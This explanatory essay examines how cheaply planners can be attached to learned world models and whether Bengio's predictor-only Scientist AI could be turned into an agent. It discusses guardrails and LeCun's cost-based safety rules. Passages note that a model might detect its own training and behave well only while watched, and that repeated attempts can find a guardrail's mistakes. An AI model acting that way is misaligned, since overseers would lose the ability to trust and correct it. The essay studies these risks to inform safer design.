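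Success rates fell when Sun and colleagues repeated the tests under a stricter protocol, which removes tasks that are already solved at the start and fixes faults in how the benchmark scores Reacher and TwoRoom. INTACT's average fell to 83.3% and CEM's to 65.5%, and on Reacher alone INTACT fell from 97.7% to 49.6%. The ranking did not change, but the near-perfect Reacher score that Nguyen and colleagues report may be inflated in the same way.

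### Learning how to improve a plan

Sommer and Schilling kept the search and shortened it. Their planner, RP1, has a learned rule for changing a plan where CEM has resampling and gradient descent has a fixed step:

1. Start with a plan a₀ in which every action is zero.
2. Roll the world model forward and estimate the remaining number of steps to the goal, vₖ.
3. Compute the slope gₖ, which gives the effect of a small change in each action on that estimate.
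4. Let a small network f propose a change: aₖ₊₁ = clip(aₖ + f(aₖ, vₖ, gₖ)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plan has had eight changes.

The clip keeps every action within 2.5 standard deviations of the recorded ones. The network receives neither the current state nor the goal, so it can't memorise which action suits which situation. It has to learn what to do with a score and a slope, including when to ignore the slope. Training lowers

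v_K + 0.3 × (v₁ + … + v_K)/K

by differentiating through the frozen world model, with K = 8. The second term rewards plans that improve early.

RP1 needs 9 rollouts per decision, counting the first evaluation, and CEM needs 9,000, but RP1 was only 13 times faster on one graphics processor. This is because CEM processes 300 candidates in parallel at each of its 150 successive steps, while RP1 still has 9 × 5 = 45 successive steps and must also calculate the slopes. When 50 planners shared the processor, it had no idle capacity left for CEM's extra candidates, and RP1 was 67 times faster. The saving in rollouts therefore helps most when one machine runs many robots.

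RP1 also succeeded more often than CEM. With LeWorldModel, it reached 99.3% of TwoRoom goals 100 steps away (73.0% for CEM), 95.3% of Reacher poses under the stricter standard (80.3% for CEM), and 85.3% of Cube goals 100 steps away (77.7% for CEM). The CEM figures are for whichever objective suited it better.

RP1 needs new training for every world model and every goal distance, and all the tests were in simulation. Although RP1 learned only from recordings, Sommer and Schilling chose among its saved versions by running 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, model and distance. At a minute per episode, that would take a real robot 30 days.

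RP1 can also exploit errors in the model. On Cube, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper after a missed grasp. Sommer and Schilling ran the planner, added 3,600 of its episodes to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. Success for goals 25 steps away rose from 92.7% to 95.0%. With PLDM as the world model, two such rounds raised success from 85.3% to 93.3%.

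### A good first guess and a short check

An agent doesn't have to choose between a full search and an unchecked guess. Sun and colleagues tried several amounts of search with the same INTACT models:

| How the agent chooses | Candidates | Average success | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's plan, unchecked | 0 | 95.3% | 85.8% |
| A small search around that plan | 384 | 96.9% | 92.2% |
| Full CEM, starting from that plan | 9,000 | 93.8% | 93.6% |
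| Full CEM without the network | 9,000 | 80.9% | 88.4% |

The small search uses about 4% as many candidates as the full search and has the best average. Extending the search to 9,000 candidates lowered the average, as expected if a longer search finds more of the model's mistakes. On PushT, however, both full searches beat the unchecked plan, including the one that started from scratch.

Liu and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations their AntMaze planners used per episode. The original gradient search used 131 trillion. Taking a single proposal from a network used only 0.25 trillion but succeeded far less often. Using the world model to select from a handful of proposals (eight at each of the lower levels and sixteen at the top) took 0.36 trillion, about 360 times fewer than the gradient search, and succeeded 68.7% of the time, which is about as often.

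Most of that reduction in computation came from the upper levels, which set sub-goals. In a test on one of the models, replacing the search at the bottom level alone cut the computation from 132 to 113 trillion operations, while replacing it at every level cut it to 1.6 trillion.

Two other systems support this combination. *LeFlow* (2026) generates a path of latent states instead of a list of actions, then checks candidates by rolling the world model forward. This cut total planning time about tenfold on four benchmarks, and the check was essential for rejecting paths the agent could not follow. *IMWM* (2026) tests whether a better world model would make the proposals unnecessary. With the true dynamics in place of the learned predictor and the same limited CEM budget, the search was still the bottleneck because too few of its candidates fell in promising regions, so better prediction alone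 evidently won't let planning run on little computation.

### How long different tasks can wait

Whether any of this slows an agent down depends on how soon the task needs a decision.

A glass slipping out of a robot hand falls its first centimetre in about 45 milliseconds. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner would need about 350 times as long to choose one action, and the 1.48-second CEM search over 30 times as long. INTACT's 5 milliseconds would fit within the fall, but a camera taking 30 pictures a second may need 33 milliseconds to deliver the next image. Engineers would normally use a touch sensor and a simple controller to respond to the slip, and keep the planner for slower choices such as where to put the glass.

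A web page usually stays the same while an agent plans its next action. Suppose the agent considers three clicks, has a language model predict the page after each one, and asks the model to score each prediction three times. At five seconds a call, the 12 calls take a minute if the agent makes them one after another, or ten seconds if it makes all the predictions at once and then all the scores at once. Either delay is acceptable for filling in a form, but could cause the agent to lose an auction. Expense is more likely to limit planning than time, since a company running a million such tasks would pay for many extra calls.

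Business decisions leave even more time for planning. A firm that picks one of three options every month and plans a year ahead has 3¹² = 531,441 possible plans, and a tree that merges their shared early steps has 797,160 nodes. One processor could finish the entire tree in under three days at Cosmos's 300 milliseconds per prediction, or in 27 minutes at V-JEPA 2-AC's speed. The firm would have more trouble finding a model that predicts its business a year ahead and agreeing on what to maximise.

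### Whether cost is a brake

There are good reasons to think that planning still takes too much computation. Models that generate video are still slow, and some tasks need detail that a compact latent state may drop. Long plans take more computation than the formula suggests, because the number of candidates has to grow with the horizon. In the earlier example where one random six-step plan in a million works, blind sampling needs about six million model steps, which would take over three hours at V-JEPA 2-AC's speed and three weeks at Cosmos's. Refinement and sub-goals shorten this greatly, but only when the score reflects partial progress. Chance multiplies the work again. If the firm's model had to sample 100 possible outcomes for every plan, the 27 minutes would become almost two days.

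The shortcuts also fall short where saving computation would matter most. Unchecked networks did worse than search on PushT and AntMaze, and in Go, MuZero played much better when it searched after training. All the fast planners described here learned from recordings of the task they were tested on, and INTACT's shared version still had a separate action network for each task. An agent that meets an unfamiliar problem has no such recordings, so it has to search without these savings.

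Slow planning seems more likely to delay an agent than to make it unworkable, at least for tasks that can wait. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, picked up cups at 16 seconds a movement. When speed matters and recordings exist, training can replace the search. In three simulated tasks, 20 minutes of training did this with no loss of success. If there are no recordings, a slow planner can produce them. MuZero and Dreamer likewise do most or all of their planning in training, so the resulting policy runs quickly.

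The computation needed for planning still rules out only tasks that are fast, long and unfamiliar, such as a robot improvising a repair on moving machinery. For most other tasks, the time per decision affects how many agents someone can afford to run and how quickly they react, but it gives little reason to expect that no one will turn a good predictor with a workable objective into an agent.

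## What the evidence means for AI designed to predict and not to act

If engineers can attach a planner to a good predictor with little new data or computing, leaving the planner out may not keep the predictor passive for long. This matters most for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would know as much as the agents leading AI companies are building but would only explain and forecast. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose it as an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* because they worry that such agents could deceive people or resist shutdown.

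Scientist AI is still a design. Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026) describes the work as unfinished. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says LawZero must first demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train it at the scale of the leading models.

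### Theories and probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. The other, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct, averaged over the weighted theories. Suppose two theories about a drug trial have equal weight, but one puts the risk of liver damage at 40% and the other at 2%. Scientist AI should answer 21%, whereas a system that had settled on one theory might answer 2%.

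Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns from records of who said what. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded as someone's claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The researchers hope this will let it learn from human writing without picking up human goals.

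In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues name three properties that make a system an agent: intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it), affordances (the actions open to the system), and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they describe. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

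In the cart example, only the whole system had all three, so a system can have agency even when none of its parts does. Bengio and colleagues accept this for language models, noting that a program can use one to pursue goals by writing them into the model's input, even if nobody trained the model to pursue those goals.

### How a predictor might acquire goals by accident

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. A predictor trained with rewards for long-term accuracy could score better by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data, with an objective that doesn't depend on the effects of the system's answers. The 2026 paper calls this consequence invariance.

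Some forecasts make themselves true. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing keeps its depositors calm, and the real risk stays at 5%. A forecast of 90% would start a run on the bank and make the real risk 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system with a hidden goal could pick whichever one served it. The 2025 proposal avoids this by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The 2026 paper instead looks for every probability q that satisfies

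q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor, y the event and x the context. Separate code then chooses among the solutions by written criteria, such as taking the least harmful. This code compares consequences and picks one, so it is already a very small planner, although people can read and check it.

A theory could also contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be rare because each extra bit in a theory halves its initial weight. Ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any data are considered. They also warn that the risks of agency could return if people ask Scientist AI for plans, since searching for a plan likely to reach a goal resembles maximising a reward.

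The 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all untrained predictors are grouped so that those in each group have about the same training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

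Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all support the same plan. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

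This is meant only as an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. All of a network's answers come from the same weights, so one mistake about what harms people could cause thousands of related errors. The proof is a few lines of algebra. The argument gives a reason to expect accidental agency to be rare, but it depends on C and R, which nobody can calculate directly and which still need evidence.

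LawZero has also studied whether a language model could tell that it is in training, which would help a model with hidden goals behave well only while developers were watching. The researchers disturbed the internal signals of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters as the models processed one sentence of a text. The models could easily identify the sentence, and could learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which is common in training. This suggests that a model may be able to detect its own training from its internal signals, though that ability is far from having hidden goals.

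### Turning answers into choices

Deliberate conversion doesn't depend on any of this. Suppose a clinic wants its patients to miss fewer appointments. A program could use a question-answering predictor as follows:

1. List some actions, such as text reminders, phone calls and evening appointments.
2. For each one, ask how likely it is that patients will miss fewer than 5% of appointments next month if the clinic takes that action.
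3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the description of the situation and return to step 1.

The program chooses the action a that maximises Q(goal | situation, do(a)), the predicted probability of reaching the goal if action a is taken in that situation. If the probabilities for three actions are 30%, 45% and 35%, and the 45% is for phoning patients, the clinic phones its patients.

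The predictor lacks four parts of this loop:

| Missing part | What could supply it |
|---|---|
| Candidate actions | A person, a language model or the predictor itself |
| Objective | A sentence that states the goal |
| Means of acting | Staff who follow the advice, or software with access to email, money or machines |
| Feedback | New observations, added to the next question |

Scientist AI returns probabilities and doesn't write plans, so candidate actions look like the hardest part to supply. But the 2026 paper claims that a good enough predictor could in principle also generate text, if someone queried it for the probability of each possible next word. The 2025 proposal describes a method that doesn't compare actions, in which a program repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent with a certain goal would do next and then does it.

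Feedback is easier to add. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. Bengio and colleagues chose this design partly to prevent the system from forming lasting goals, but they point out that anyone who wanted an agent could include its earlier answers and new observations in the next question. A text file would be enough to store this information between questions.

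The 2025 proposal already contains most of such a loop for scientific research. A generator proposes experiments and favours those expected to do most to settle which theory is right. People carry them out, and the results go back into the data. The system therefore has candidate actions, an objective and feedback, and relies on people only to carry out the experiments. If a laboratory replaced them with robots, the loop would run by itself without any change to the predictor.

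### Whether the evidence from robots and games transfers

The clinic's loop works the same way as the cart's, except that it uses questions instead of arithmetic. Versions of this loop have worked with a robot-arm model trained mostly on video and with language models that predict web pages. In each case, the planner was small compared with the predictor.

In some ways Scientist AI would be easier to turn into an agent than a robot's world model. V-JEPA 2 needed a new predictor before it could take actions as input, and many robot planners failed because the distance between latent states was a poor measure of progress. Scientist AI would accept both the action and the goal as sentences, and a planner could use the probability it returned directly as the action's score.

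*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, then so is an "Engineer AI" that designs things, because both depend on a model of the world. As proposed, the Engineer AI would have to prove that its designs are safe, and ordinary software would check the proofs. But someone who only wanted results could use the same world model and skip the proofs.

One objection is that a predictor can learn what usually accompanies an action without learning what the action causes, as in the bear example. Bengio and colleagues observe that most questions people ask don't involve predicting an effect from a full set of causes, so a system could answer most questions well and still be a poor guide to action.

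However, Scientist AI has to answer questions about interventions, because one of its main uses is to check actions proposed by other AI systems. To block a harmful action, it has to predict the harm that the action would cause. The 2026 paper also requires training on questions about the effects of the predictor's own published answers. A system that can estimate how likely an action is to cause harm can probably also estimate how likely it is to achieve a goal. A planner could use those estimates to select the action most likely to succeed, just as a guardrail uses estimates of harm to reject actions. Improving Scientist AI as a guardrail should therefore also make it easier to turn into an agent.

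A more serious objection is that the experiments were narrow. The robots moved cups and boxes, the web agents completed short errands, and people or programs could check the results within minutes. WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. Running a company for five years would require much longer predictions, and its owners might disagree about what counts as success. Nobody has attached a planner to a predictor trained the way LawZero proposes.

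The evidence suggests that someone with access to a working Scientist AI could probably build an agent for short tasks with clear goals, using little more than a program that asks it questions. It is much less certain that the agent could carry out long, complicated plans. Today's systems have had weak results with such plans, but this is not very reassuring, because many of their failures came from wrong predictions, and Scientist AI is supposed to predict far better.

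Search might also pick out actions that the predictor wrongly rates highly. The 2026 paper argues that overconfident answers become rare with enough training, but accepts that some will remain. Suppose the best action has a 70% chance of success, and the predictor wrongly gives 99% to one bad action in 10,000. A program that compares 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of including such an error. A program that compares 10,000 has a 63% chance, and would then choose a bad action. These errors limit how much an agent gains from a very large search, but searching short lists of sensible actions would still work. They don't make the agent safe, since a plan that fails can do a lot of damage.

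None of these experiments tests whether a predictor could acquire goals by accident. The robot models took no actions until someone attached a planner, as Bengio and colleagues would expect. But the models were too small and specialised to show what a very capable predictor would do.

### The proposers' replies

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal warns that bad actors could turn Scientist AI into an agent without safeguards, perhaps for military or economic purposes, and it relies on guardrails, security and law to stop them. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees don't rule out using the predictor in an agent, and it leaves misuse and the safety of such agents outside its scope.

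The guardrail would be another copy of Scientist AI. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail compares the risk of some specified harm H with and without the release:

increase in risk = logit Q(H | do(release)) − logit Q(H | do(withhold))

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

Small risks can add up. Fifty answers that each raise the logit of harm by just under a threshold of 0.1 could together raise it by nearly 5. That would multiply the odds of harm by almost 150, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 670. The 2026 paper suggests giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers. Withholding an answer also has to be safe. A guardrail supervising a moving car, for example, needs a safe action to fall back on.

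This reply depends heavily on restricted access, because a guardrail only works on people who can't remove it. A developer who runs Scientist AI on its own servers can refuse questions and watch for suspicious patterns. But a clinic manager looking for advice and a program controlling the clinic could send the same three questions, so the developer would often have to judge the possible harm without knowing whether a person or a program was choosing the actions. If the weights leaked, anyone with enough computing power could run the predictor without the guardrail. Outside researchers have already built new planners on the published weights of LeWorldModel.

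Bengio believes that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and needs strong governance, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). The 2025 proposal calls for legislation and international treaties, and suggests that people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one.

Scientist AI could also supervise agents that other people build. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty before the agent went ahead, and controls that don't depend on the same predictor would add further checks. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would have to keep up with the companies whose agents it wants to supervise.

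In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent that combines a language model with a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but the computation can still be impractical. They also show that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

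These results rule out a guarantee, which a probabilistic guardrail doesn't offer anyway. They don't show how many harmful actions would get through, which depends partly on how often an agent can try again. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that keeps proposing new versions will get one approved after about 1,000 attempts on average. Repeated attempts can find the guardrail's mistakes, much as CEM can find a world model's.

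One reply from the proposers is that attaching a planner can be part of the design. The 2025 proposal suggests that Scientist AI, turned into an agent and surrounded by guardrails, would be a good starting point for a safer agent. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can audit would handle actions such as searching or using tools. Easy conversion helps here because the goal would be visible in the code and people could change it without retraining the predictor.

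That advantage lasts only while operators keep the planner separate. They could save time and money by training a network to imitate the planner's choices. In the household game ALFWorld, such a network performed almost as well as one-step lookahead. The goal would then be in the network's weights, where nobody could read it, and the agent would no longer need the predictor to choose its actions.

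### LeCun's planner with a constrained objective

Yann LeCun includes a planner from the start and tries to make the system safe through the planner's objective. In his 2022 architecture, which he later called objective-driven AI, engineers permanently fix one part of the planner's cost function so that learning can't change the system's basic drives. Another part is trained to estimate future costs. Safety rules are additional cost terms, which LeCun calls guardrails. He argues that such a system can't ignore its guardrails the way a language model can ignore an instruction, because it chooses what to do only by minimising the total cost.

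Suppose a robot has to carry hot soup across a room. It scores each route by its length in metres, adds 100 if its world model predicts that it will pass within a metre of a child, and takes the route with the lowest score. The direct route is 5 metres long but passes close to the child, so it scores 105. A detour of 8 metres that stays clear of the child scores 8, so the robot takes the detour.

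But the planner only avoids harm that the world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that the child will step aside, the planner gives the direct route a penalty of 5 and the robot takes it. The engineers also have to list the harms in advance, since a rule about children won't make the robot avoid a sleeping dog.

Scientist AI's guardrail has the same weaknesses, since it also relies on predicted harm and on people's descriptions of what to avoid. The main difference is that LeCun's planner weighs the task against the safety rules in a single search, while in Bengio's design one system proposes an action and another can veto it, whatever the benefit. In LeCun's planner, a large enough reward for the task could therefore outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule, unless engineers make the rule absolute. Bengio's veto is better protection if the two systems make different mistakes,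 but if both use the same predictor, they may share the error that made a harmful action look safe.

Neither design prevents someone with full control of the system from changing its purpose. In LeCun's architecture, that person could rewrite the cost function, and with Scientist AI, they could write a loop that queries the predictor. Writing the loop takes slightly more work, but it could be a short program if the predictor already handles actions and goals described in words.
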